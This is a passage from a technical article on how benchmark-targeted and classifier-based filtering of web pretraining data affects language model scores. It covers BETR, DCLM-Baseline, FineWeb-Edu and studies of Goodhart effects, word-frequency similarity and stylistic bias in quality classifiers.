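where *L* is the prediction error in bits per byte, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are further fitted constants. A second, S-shaped curve converts the error on each benchmark into accuracy. Together the two curves predict a dataset's accuracy for any amount of computation, assuming the best split between parameters and tokens.

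The compute multiplier comes from comparing two such predictions. If a model needs 4.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach some accuracy with unfiltered data and 10²¹ with filtered data, the multiplier at that accuracy is 4.7. The researchers averaged this ratio over the range of accuracies reached with both datasets.

BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered data was 4.7 on both pools. It was 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline on DCLM-RefinedWeb, 2.5 over DCLM-Baseline on Nemotron-CC, and 2.8 over Nemotron-CC HQ. The multiplier varied widely between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy and 9.5 for PIQA, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is in particular documents, as scientific facts are, and less well when a skill comes from reading text of all kinds.

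The gains look smaller in percentage points, because accuracy rises slowly with computation. The researchers also trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, far more text per parameter than most other runs used. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Core average was 63.3% for the unfiltered data, 64.8% for DCLM-Baseline and 66.5% for BETR. Ten repeated runs at the smaller scale had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so BETR's 1.7-point lead over DCLM-Baseline is unlikely to be chance.

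### Targeting one benchmark at a time

The researchers also built a separate dataset for each of the ten benchmarks and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens from each. These are some of the results on DCLM-RefinedWeb, in percent:

| Target | PIQA | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 78.2 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 |
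| PIQA | 82.6 | 27.0 | 17.3 | 66.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 75.1 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 81.1 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 81.3 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

Each model did best, or tied for best, on the benchmark its data was selected for. The contrast was most striking on MMLU, where the model trained on pages selected for MMLU scored 53.0% and the one trained on pages selected for PIQA scored 27.0%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and the model trained on unfiltered pages scored only 27.4%. At this scale, neither unfiltered pages nor pages selected for PIQA teach a model to answer MMLU questions, so selecting for PIQA did not destroy an ability that unfiltered pages would have given the model.

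Training on unfiltered data gave a score of 33.7% on TriviaQA. Selecting pages for PIQA cut that score roughly in half, selecting for WinoGrande lowered it by 12 points, and even selecting for MMLU, another test of knowledge, lowered it by more than eight. The pages that answer trivia questions are scattered across the web, and a filter with a narrow target discards most of them. Five of the ten single-benchmark datasets produced a lower Core average than unfiltered data, and the other five produced a higher one.

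Selecting pages for one benchmark sometimes improved scores on another. Selecting for ARC-Easy raised MMLU to 48.1%, and selecting for WinoGrande gave the best Lambada score of any dataset. Much the same pages evidently help with science questions and MMLU, and both WinoGrande and Lambada depend on following a short narrative.

On every benchmark, targeting all ten together gave a better result than unfiltered data but a worse one than the dataset specialised for that benchmark. This is the same fixed-budget trade-off as in the two-skill example. Useful pages replaced useless ones, but the ten benchmarks had to share 140 billion tokens.

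### What happened on 39 other tasks

To see what the Core benchmarks leave out, the researchers assembled a second suite of 39 tasks, called Noncore. It includes arithmetic, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, law-school admission questions and biomedical research questions, and none of its tasks overlaps with Core. They also ran BETR with these 39 tasks as the target. The results below, in percent, come from the models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

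| Selection | DCLM-RefinedWeb: Core | DCLM-RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: Core | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC HQ | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

In both pools, the dataset selected for Core ranks first on Core but third on the other tasks, behind DCLM-Baseline. Mizrahi and colleagues describe this rank reversal as an example of Goodhart's law.

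On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Core-targeted model and the unfiltered model both averaged 44.2% on the 39 tasks. On Nemotron-CC, targeting Core raised the average by 3.5 points over the unfiltered model, while DCLM-Baseline raised it by 5.4. A developer who targeted Core would therefore have ended up with a model at least as good, on average, on the other tasks as one trained on unfiltered text, but would have missed a larger improvement.

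That 44.2% average includes a loss in one of the paper's five task categories. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the Core-targeted model beat the unfiltered one in the other four, by 3.5 points in language understanding and by about one point or less in the rest. In symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, algebra and formal puzzles, it scored 20.8%, compared with 22.5% for the unfiltered model. Since 15 of the 39 tasks belong to that category, the loss cancelled the gains. Core has no benchmark devoted to calculation, so pages of worked arithmetic had little similarity to the questions used for selection. On Nemotron-CC, the selection improved all five categories, including symbolic problem solving.

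The Core score also became a misleading guide to performance on other tasks. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, moving from unfiltered data to DCLM-Baseline added 1.5 points on Core and 2.1 on the other 39 tasks. If the same ratio had held for the Core-targeted model, it would have scored about 48.7% on those 39 tasks, 4.5 points higher than it did.

### Leakage and unequal exposure

Leaked test answers are a weak alternative explanation. The Core average barely changed when the researchers targeted test questions instead of training questions, or when they removed text that overlapped with the tests. To remove this text, they searched DCLM-RefinedWeb for runs of 8 to 13 words shared with Core test questions. They cut each match along with up to 200 characters on either side, and dropped any page that this would have split more than ten times. Even if the model had memorised Core answers, that could explain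 its higher Core score but not why it fell behind DCLM-Baseline on other tasks.

A more serious concern is that the two methods that did best on the 39 tasks had an advantage. When the researchers targeted those tasks, they used every available example without separating training questions from test questions, so the scores of 46.4% and 50.6% don't measure performance on unseen material. Using test questions made little difference for Core, which suggests that it mattered little here too, although nobody ran the same check on the 39 tasks.

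DCLM-Baseline's advantage is harder to interpret. The 39 tasks come from the evaluation suite that Li and colleagues assembled for their testbed, and they chose the examples for their classifier by trying candidates and comparing benchmark results. If those results included the 39 tasks, as seems likely, then the tasks were an implicit target of DCLM-Baseline. The rank reversal would then partly reflect each filter doing well on its own target. The comparison with unfiltered data does not have this problem, and it supports the milder reading, in which targeting Core helped less on other tasks and did harm mainly on symbolic tasks in one pool.

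Each figure in the table comes from a single model, and the researchers report no repeated runs for the 39-task average, so the 0.1-point difference between DCLM-Baseline and the selection for the 39 tasks is not meaningful. The gap of about two points between DCLM-Baseline and the selection for Core is more credible because it appeared on both pools.

### A second experiment on side effects

Another team, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), tested BETR with different benchmarks in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They targeted seven tasks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, and held out four others: Lambada, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. They selected pages from two corpora that had already been filtered for quality, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens. BETR raised the average score on the seven targets but lowered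 it on the four held-out tasks. A narrower target and a cleaner pool may both have contributed to the loss. When a pool contains less junk, stricter selection has to discard useful pages.

Their main interest was a much cruder method that looks only at how often words occur. It relies on the unigram cross-entropy,

UCE(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*),

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word *w*, *P*(*w*) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the training text contributes 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark. If selection doubles its frequency, it contributes 9. The filter removes the documents that raise the total most, until the remaining text has word frequencies closer to the benchmark's.

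This filter raised the targeted scores without BETR's side effect of lowering scores on held-out tasks. With the larger model on FineWeb-Edu, a random sample of pages gave 62.8% on the targets and 44.9% on the held-out tasks, while the filtered pages gave 64.6% and 45.6%. Kim and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds and found similar results in the other settings. So targeting does not always lower held-out scores, and the way a method measures similarity makes a difference. However, their held-out tasks were a fairly easy test, because the tasks' vocabulary overlapped with the targets' about as much as the targets' vocabularies overlapped with each other.

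A model can score higher on many of these benchmarks by becoming familiar with their wording as well as by learning facts, because it doesn't have to write an answer. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. When Kim and colleagues kept smaller and smaller shares of DCLM, accuracy on the targets rose almost in a straight line as the cross-entropy fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit. They saw no such trend on the held-out tasks.

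Familiar wording can't explain all of BETR's effect. In one of the four settings, BETR matched or beat the word-frequency filter on the targets despite changing the word frequencies much less. It may also select for other features of style. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which uses BETR as a comparison method, hypothesizes that its own method scored higher because BETR's embeddings mix a text's meaning with its surface style. If so, a page could score well because it sounds like an exam question.

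If part of the gain comes from familiarity with wording, that part might shrink once developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test their models after this post-training, though they note that Li and colleagues' results suggest improvements from better pretraining data usually persist. Kim and colleagues leave the question open too. Both teams worked with English text. BETR's classifier and the word-frequency measure both split text at spaces, so neither would work unchanged in Chinese or Japanese.

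### Targeting many benchmarks

Selecting pages for the 39 tasks gave more encouraging results. The selection did not use Core, and the researchers avoided revising the method in response to its Core scores. The resulting models still scored 65.0% and 66.6% on Core, slightly above DCLM-Baseline on both pools. DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage, since the suite used to develop it includes several of the Core benchmarks. Targeting a broad set of tasks thus worked about as well on unseen benchmarks as a hand-tuned filter.

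To find out how many benchmarks this takes, the researchers put the 39 tasks in two random orders and targeted the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and all 39. The Core average hardly changed between one and five benchmarks, then rose steadily and was still rising at 39. This pattern held for both orders and both pools. One explanation is that the first few tasks each add pages that suit only that task, and that a wide range of useful material ranks highly only when the targets cover many subjects. The researchers did not test this explanation, and two orders are too few to show precisely where the rise begins.

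They also tried replacing the benchmarks with text collections that people often regard as high quality. In this comparison, models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 140 billion tokens. Training on unfiltered data gave a Core score of 56.0%, while training on pages selected for their similarity to the 39 tasks gave 60.9%.

| Target of the selection | Core average |
|---|---|
| GitHub (computer code) | 52.3% |
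| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 56.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline's own positive examples | 60.2% |
| DM Mathematics (school-level problems) | 60.4% |
| All of these together | 59.6% |

Pages that resemble Wikipedia were no better than unfiltered pages, and pages that resemble scientific papers were worse. The strong result for mathematics problems is surprising because Core is mostly about facts and common sense. The two best collections consist largely of questions or instructions followed by answers, so their format may partly explain their results. Format alone is not enough, though, since StackExchange has the same format and hardly helped.

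Even a broad set of target tasks can leave out some abilities. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, selecting for the 39 tasks lowered HellaSwag from 60.5% to 58.3% and PIQA from 80.7% to 79.4%, compared with no filtering. Both scores also fell by about two points on Nemotron-CC. The PIQA multipliers were 0.5 and 0.4, so reaching the same score would take two to two and a half times as much computation with the selected pages as with unfiltered ones. The 39 tasks lean towards exams, calculation and reading, whereas HellaSwag and PIQA concern everyday activities. Kim and colleagues similarly found that models trained on C4, an older web corpus, did better on HellaSwag and PIQA but worse on science questions than models trained on DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. In the BETR experiment, gains on other Core benchmarks outweighed the losses, so the rise in the average hid them.

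There seem to be many ways to choose good data. The selection for the 39 tasks and DCLM-Baseline shared only 32% of the documents in their top 10%, but they produced models with almost identical averages on both suites. The two BETR selections shared 47% and produced models with different strengths. A developer therefore can't judge how similar two models will be from how many pages their training sets share.

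### How much of the pool to keep

All of these comparisons kept 10% of the tokens. The researchers also trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC, as ranked for Core, and on the whole pool. The strictest selection gave the best Core accuracy for small amounts of computation, up to about 10²¹ operations. Around 10²² operations the best choice was 10%, and beyond 10²³ it was 30%. They summarise the trend as

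*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25,

where *F* is the best percentage to keep and *C* is the number of operations. Sixteen times as much computation therefore doubles the share of the pool worth keeping. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the best fit was *F* = 6 × 10⁻³ × *C*^0.14, which rises more slowly:

| Training computation (operations) | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
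| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

The formula for Nemotron-CC gives somewhat different values from the 3% and 30% in the paper's summary, because the summary reports the best of the four rates that the researchers tried. The formula also assumes that a developer with more computation uses it for both a larger model and more text. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added only text, the best rate rose from 3% to 10% but did not reach 30% in the range they considered. Model size therefore seems to account for much of the effect.

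Filters may therefore become less narrow as models grow, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that light filtering with a diverse target could remove the conflict between specialised and general ability. Their evidence is indirect because they judged each rate by accuracy on Core, the suite they had targeted, and the best rate for other tasks could differ. The largest models used to fit the curve took 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation to about 17 times that amount.

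Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), another group that includes Apple researchers, dispute the trend in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They varied the share of data that a quality classifier kept, the size of the model and the length of training. After allowing for noise, they found no clear relationship between computation and the best share, and they attribute the disagreement to extrapolation in the BETR study. Their own experiments could easily have missed such a trend. By the 6*ND* formula, the models in their training settings used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 9 × 10²⁰ operations, and across that range the Nemotron-CC formula predicts that the best share rises only from about 2% to 7%. They also used a different pool and ranked pages by resemblance to reference texts, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. The best share to keep probably grows with scale, at a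 speed that depends on the pool.

The fitted curves also don't account for a developer running out of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens, which Mizrahi and colleagues describe as typical of production models, would take about 24 passes through that text. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition starts to diminish after about four passes. Keeping the top 30% would reduce the number to about eight, so a shortage of text is a separate reason to filter less strictly.

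Experiments by Mohri and colleagues help to explain why larger models can use weaker pages. The researchers added more documents, with the words in random order, to a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The additions hurt a model with 15 million parameters. They improved a model with 330 million parameters after about 11 billion tokens of training, except when the scrambled text was eight times the size of the original sample, and the researchers expected that version to catch up with longer training. A scrambled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a large enough model can learn from that while keeping the disorder separate from its knowledge of normal sentences. The pages that a benchmark-targeted filter discards are much less damaged than scrambled text, and many contain facts that don't resemble any benchmark example.

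## Quality filters adjusted until benchmark scores rise

Unlike BETR's selection rule, most quality filters don't use benchmark questions. A team collects examples of good text, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that score highest. Nait Saada and colleagues call this classifier-based quality filtering. Benchmarks become an implicit target when the team trains models on the selected pages and changes the examples or the cut-off until benchmark scores improve.

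### How DCLM-Baseline got its definition of quality

Li and colleagues recorded these decisions in unusual detail. They first compared seven ways of filtering a cleaned web corpus, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the output of each. One method ranked pages by how likely other pages were to link to them, another used a language model to judge whether each page was helpful, and another kept text that a small language model could predict well. The main score was an average over 22 tasks that give steady results even for small models. (The paper calls this average CORE, but it covers a different suite from the ten Core benchmarks in the BETR study.) On every task, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy. The cleaned corpus without further filtering scored 27.5, and three of the seven methods scored lower. The best method, a fastText classifier, scored 30.2.

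This classifier learns from about 200,000 examples of good text and as many of ordinary text. The ordinary examples always came from the cleaned crawl, but Li and colleagues tried several sources for the good ones. They tested Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, and a mixture of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books that imitates the reference text for OpenAI's GPT-3. They also tried a new combination of OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with popular posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each option they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. The last column below follows from the averages for the 22 tasks and for all 53:

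| Examples of good text | Share kept | 22 main tasks | MMLU accuracy | All 53 tasks | Other 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% | 21.4 | 7.5 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% | 19.1 | 7.3 |
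| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% | 18.7 | 7.3 |

The combination in the first row became the filter for DCLM-Baseline. Its developers chose OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 because the resulting model scored 3.5 points higher on the 22 tasks than the best of the conventional choices. Wikipedia, which many people would consider the better text, did much worse. Someone who saw only the finished filter might think the developers simply liked clear answers to questions.

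In this comparison, nearly all of the advantage is on the 22 main tasks. On the other 31, the four definitions of quality produced almost the same average when each kept 10% of the pages. This is weak evidence that the benefit is narrow, because models of this size were close to guessing on many of the 31 tasks, where better data can't show much benefit. A later comparison with more training is more favorable to the filter. After about 280 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline averaged 48.9 on the main tasks and 19.7 on the others, versus 41.9 and 12.2 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus. The 31 tasks are still only a partial check, because Li and colleagues could see those results throughout the project.

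The best cut-off also depended on which average the researchers used. Keeping 10% of the pages scored best on the 22 tasks and on MMLU, while keeping 15% scored 0.1 points higher across all 53 tasks. The researchers could not repeat many runs, so either difference could be noise.

Li and colleagues also tested whether adding reputable sources (Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts) would improve on filtered web pages alone. The additions helped models trained on three weaker web corpora. With an early version of DCLM-Baseline, however, the additions lowered the 22-task average from 31.1 to 29.5, and the 53-task average fell too. A developer who chose data by these scores would leave the sources out. Yet Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM-Baseline are weaker at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding.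 They added separate collections of code and mathematical text for their largest model. Their tests also left out fairness, safety and languages other than English, so a filter could damage performance in any of these areas without affecting the scores.

Leaked questions do not seem to explain the gains. When the researchers removed text that matched MMLU questions and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

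### FineWeb-Edu and its uneven gains

The developers of FineWeb-Edu started with a more definite goal, which was to select educational web pages. As *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes, they had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of pages from 0 to 5 and trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. They then trained models on pages above various cut-offs and chose 3, which gave the best trade-off between tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and ARC, and other benchmarks, such as HellaSwag. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this cut-off keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the parent corpus, while a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Choosing 3 over 2 on the basis of benchmark results therefore excluded about four trillion tokens.

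Such a trade-off means that the best cut-off for one group of tasks is too strict or too lenient for another. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, reports a similar split between corpora. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, while those trained on DCLM scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better corpus on each test. Mixing is a sensible way to cover more skills, but the team that built the model found the proportions by comparing benchmark scores for different ratios, so the mixture was also implicitly targeted at the benchmarks.

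One possible reason for the uneven gains is that each corpus suits the benchmarks whose vocabulary it shares. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, tested this by training models of 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and, for the smallest models, OpenWebText. They measured the mismatch between each corpus and each of ten benchmarks by unigram cross-entropy, which Kim and colleagues also used for their word-frequency filter. A lower value means that the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. These are some of the results for the largest models, trained on 60 billion tokens, with cross-entropy first and accuracy second:

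| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 11.19; 73.7% | 11.55; 70.2% | 11.65; 60.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 11.54; 33.0% | 11.65; 28.2% | 11.74; 26.4% |
| HellaSwag | 11.21; 46.6% | 11.06; 48.5% | 11.04; 49.0% |
| PIQA | 11.62; 75.1% | 11.49; 75.9% | 11.39; 76.3% |
| SWAG (likely next events) | 11.41; 49.4% | 11.10; 52.8% | 11.24; 50.9% |

On all ten benchmarks, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy gave the best score and the one with the highest gave the worst. A developer would pick FineWeb-Edu if they judged the corpora by science questions, but C4, the oldest of the three, if they used PIQA. Missing vocabulary can't explain these differences, because each corpus contained almost every word in the benchmarks. Luck in sampling the text can't explain them either. When Chung and Kim trained small models on five different samples from each corpus, the standard deviation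 of the scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA was less than a point for every corpus.

Still, the ten results are not fully independent, because they contain only three different rankings of the same three corpora. The MMLU scores, at 24% to 25%, are also no better than guessing. A corpus with many scientific words also contains many scientific facts, so the comparison can't separate familiarity with a test's wording from knowledge of its subject. Kim and colleagues' filtering experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect, because they deliberately changed the word frequencies and scores on the target tasks rose. But in the setting reported earlier, scores rose by only about two points, while FineWeb-Edu and C4 differ by 13 points on ARC-Easy. The rise may also have other causes, because removing documents changes more than word frequencies.

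The pattern has exceptions. BLiMP presents pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. DCLM matched the test's vocabulary best, yet the DCLM model scored 61%, while the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models scored 81% and 80%. Word frequencies also did not predict results on a mathematics test or in languages other than English. Chung and Kim conclude that benchmark scores often reflect statistical similarity between the training text and the test, and less often abstract generalisation. Their data support a narrower claim, that when training on one corpus gives a higher benchmark score than training on another, part of the reason may be that the first corpus happens to resemble the benchmark more closely.

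### What the classifier's score measures

A classifier trained on good text and crawled text estimates which of the two a page came from. If it sees equal numbers of both and makes the best possible use of them, its score for document *d* is

*s*(*d*) = *p*_good(*d*) / (*p*_good(*d*) + *p*_crawl(*d*)),

where *p*_good(*d*) and *p*_crawl(*d*) are the probabilities of drawing that document from the good set and from the crawl. Dividing through by *p*_crawl(*d*) gives *s* = *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio of the first probability to the second. A document four times as likely under the good set as under the crawl scores 0.8, and one that is equally likely under both scores 0.5. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio. A kind of page can make up much of the good set and still rank low if it is common on the web too.

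Suppose a good set is half explanations and half friendly chat. The crawl is 1% explanations, 25% chat and 74% material that never appears in the good set. Explanations are 50 times as common in the good set as in the crawl, while chat is only twice as common, so the classifier ranks every explanation above every chat page. The last column below gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the good set and the pages the filter keeps.

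| Share of crawl kept | Explanations | Chat | Other | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 25% | 74% | 3.3 bits |
| 26% | 4% | 96% | 0% | 1.4 bits |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Infinite |

As the filter becomes stricter, the kept pages become more like the good set until they match it, then less like it as the chat disappears. The share of explanations rises throughout, so scores on a benchmark that rewards explanations could keep rising.

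Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. In a paper from October 2025, revised in June 2026, they filtered RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, using several good sets. These included OpenOrca (instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (text rich in facts), the OpenHermes and ELI5 combination, and the questions of ARC-Easy. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on pages selected at various levels of strictness. In general, the stricter the filter, the higher the accuracy on ARC-Easy. With a good set of mathematical web pages, however, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, perhaps because the selected pages had become too specialised.

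The researchers also measured how well each model predicted text from the good set. For a model that has learned its training data perfectly, the prediction error equals a constant plus the divergence in the table, so a lower error indicates that the selected pages are more like the good set. If filters raised scores by finding more text like the good set, the error should have kept falling as filtering got stricter. Instead, it fell at first and then rose for every good set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the good set worse than models trained on unfiltered pages did. Accuracy and prediction improved together only when the good set was the benchmark's own questions.

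Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. The highest group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Further training on that group alone improved a larger model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while training on the same amount of text from the whole of KnowledgePile did not. In effect, the filter selects crawl pages that resemble the part of the good set least like ordinary web text. They argue that this helps because the good-set documents that most resemble the crawl are likely to be the worst ones.

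Importance sampling selects documents so that the sample has the same mix as the good set. The best-known version is DSIR, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023. It estimates the same ratio *r*, but uses it to set each document's chance of selection instead of applying a cut-off. In the invented example, explanations get a weight of 50 and chat a weight of 2. Since chat is 25 times as common in the crawl, the sample contains equal amounts of each, as the good set does.

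Nait Saada and colleagues used CRISP, a method related to DSIR, rather than DSIR itself. CRISP sorts the crawl into clusters of similar pages and draws from the clusters in the proportions found in the good set. With OpenOrca as the good set, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca better, but the classifier's selection led to higher accuracy on ARC-Easy. With ARC-Easy as the good set, CRISP did better at both. Imitating a benchmark as closely as possible therefore helps when the aim is to raise the score on that benchmark alone. Imitating OpenOrca closely was less useful for ARC-Easy, apparently because most of OpenOrca is irrelevant to it.

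A further experiment suggests that a filter can select better training data than the examples that define its standard of quality. The researchers took the 20% of the crawl that ranked highest for resemblance to OpenOrca and used it as a new set of good examples. This set was large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then filtered the crawl again for resemblance to this set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that selection reached 53.8%.

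These results limit what a team can conclude when it tries several good sets and keeps the one with the best benchmark scores. The scores show that the pages selected by that filter suit the benchmarks, but not that the good set as a whole represents high quality or that more text of the same kind would be useful.

### Is there a single scale of quality?

If a classifier's score measured quality in general, higher-scoring text should be better training material for most purposes. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this idea into a test they call data-conditioning. Dataset *A* is better conditioned than dataset *B* if

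*L*(θ_*A*, *B*) ≤ *L*(θ_*B*, *B*),

where *L*(θ_*A*, *B*) is the prediction error on *B* of a model trained on *A*. In other words, training on *A* prepares a model for *B* at least as well as training on *B* does. With perfect training this would be almost impossible, because the best preparation for predicting a kind of text is that same kind of text. Real training is imperfect, and a model can sometimes learn more from clean examples than from messy ones.

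The researchers first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled. They made versions of the crawl by shuffling the words in different shares of the documents. Models trained on less shuffled versions were usually better even at predicting the more shuffled ones, so the versions formed a clear order of quality.

Datasets filtered by the OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When the researchers sorted pages into separate bands by score, the middle bands were better conditioned than the bottom 30% and the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may contain more varied text.

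This is a demanding test, and many developers would not mind failing it. Few people need a model that predicts spam accurately, and a filter may select useful pages even if it doesn't help with the rest of the web. But the result is evidence against assuming that a higher score is always better. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such filters should be seen only as a way to align training data with benchmark evaluations.

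Their other experiments support this. No single set of good examples gave the best results on every benchmark they tried, although the OpenHermes and ELI5 combination did reasonably well on all of them. They also found that the OpenOrca classifier gave higher scores to shorter documents, because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages. Removing the short texts from OpenOrca did not fix this bias, which disappeared only when they used shorter web pages as the ordinary examples. A team that watched only the benchmark scores might never have noticed this unintended preference for short documents.

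### Educational content or Wikipedia style?

A classifier can also mistake writing style for quality. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random documents from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to change the presentation but not the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

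All three classifiers gave the rewritten documents higher scores. The FineWeb-Edu average rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the Nvidia averages rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passed the cut-off of 3. That is a large share, given that FineWeb-Edu's developers kept only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens at the same cut-off. In another test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, rewriting raised the average score in each of 26 subject areas. Scores for the original documents also varied widely by subject, with science near the top, so the filter shifts the corpus towards some subjects regardless of style.

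Part of the problem may come from the language model that labeled the classifier's training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents by the same written criteria, with three students per document. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a newer Llama model. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller for typical web pages.

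These results show that presentation affects the score, but not that every extra point is a mistake. A rewritten page may be easier to learn from, and Nemotron-CC reworded web text for that reason, although only after filtering. The rewriting model may also have changed the content in places, despite its instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any models on the rewritten documents, so nobody knows whether admitting them would raise or lower benchmark scores, or how much of FineWeb-Edu's gain comes from style. The risk of deliberate abuse is clearer, because someone who wants to get propaganda into training data could have it rewritten as an encyclopedia article, much like the suppliers in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

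### The case for tuning on benchmarks

Developers need some way to choose among filters, and their own judgement may be a poor guide. Li and colleagues found that human quality ratings had only limited value in identifying good training data. That finding is partly circular, because their testbed defines good training data as data that leads to high benchmark scores. But the alternatives to benchmarks also have problems. Intuition alone would probably have favoured Wikipedia over ELI5, and developers can't wait for years of ordinary use before deciding which pages to keep.

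Gains also often carry over to tasks a team did not use to adjust its filter. DCLM-Baseline beat unfiltered pages on both suites in the BETR study. After training their largest model to follow instructions, Li and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to users' requests. The model won 16.6% of comparisons, more than the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma (10.4%) and about as many as Mistral's model (17.1%), but fewer than Llama 3 (22.9%). AlpacaEval was not among the 53 tasks, but the filter's examples of good text include instructions and answers, so the test is not very different from what the filter favors.

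Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) explicitly defend this practice in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They ran more than 100 experiments to choose Korean fine-tuning data, which consisted of questions with long worked solutions. Throughout, they monitored a "held-in" group of benchmarks: KMMLU-Redux (exam questions), MCLM (mathematics problems), HAE-RAE Bench (Korean language and culture) and, for experiments with medical data, a medical test. They used five other benchmarks only once, after making all their decisions.

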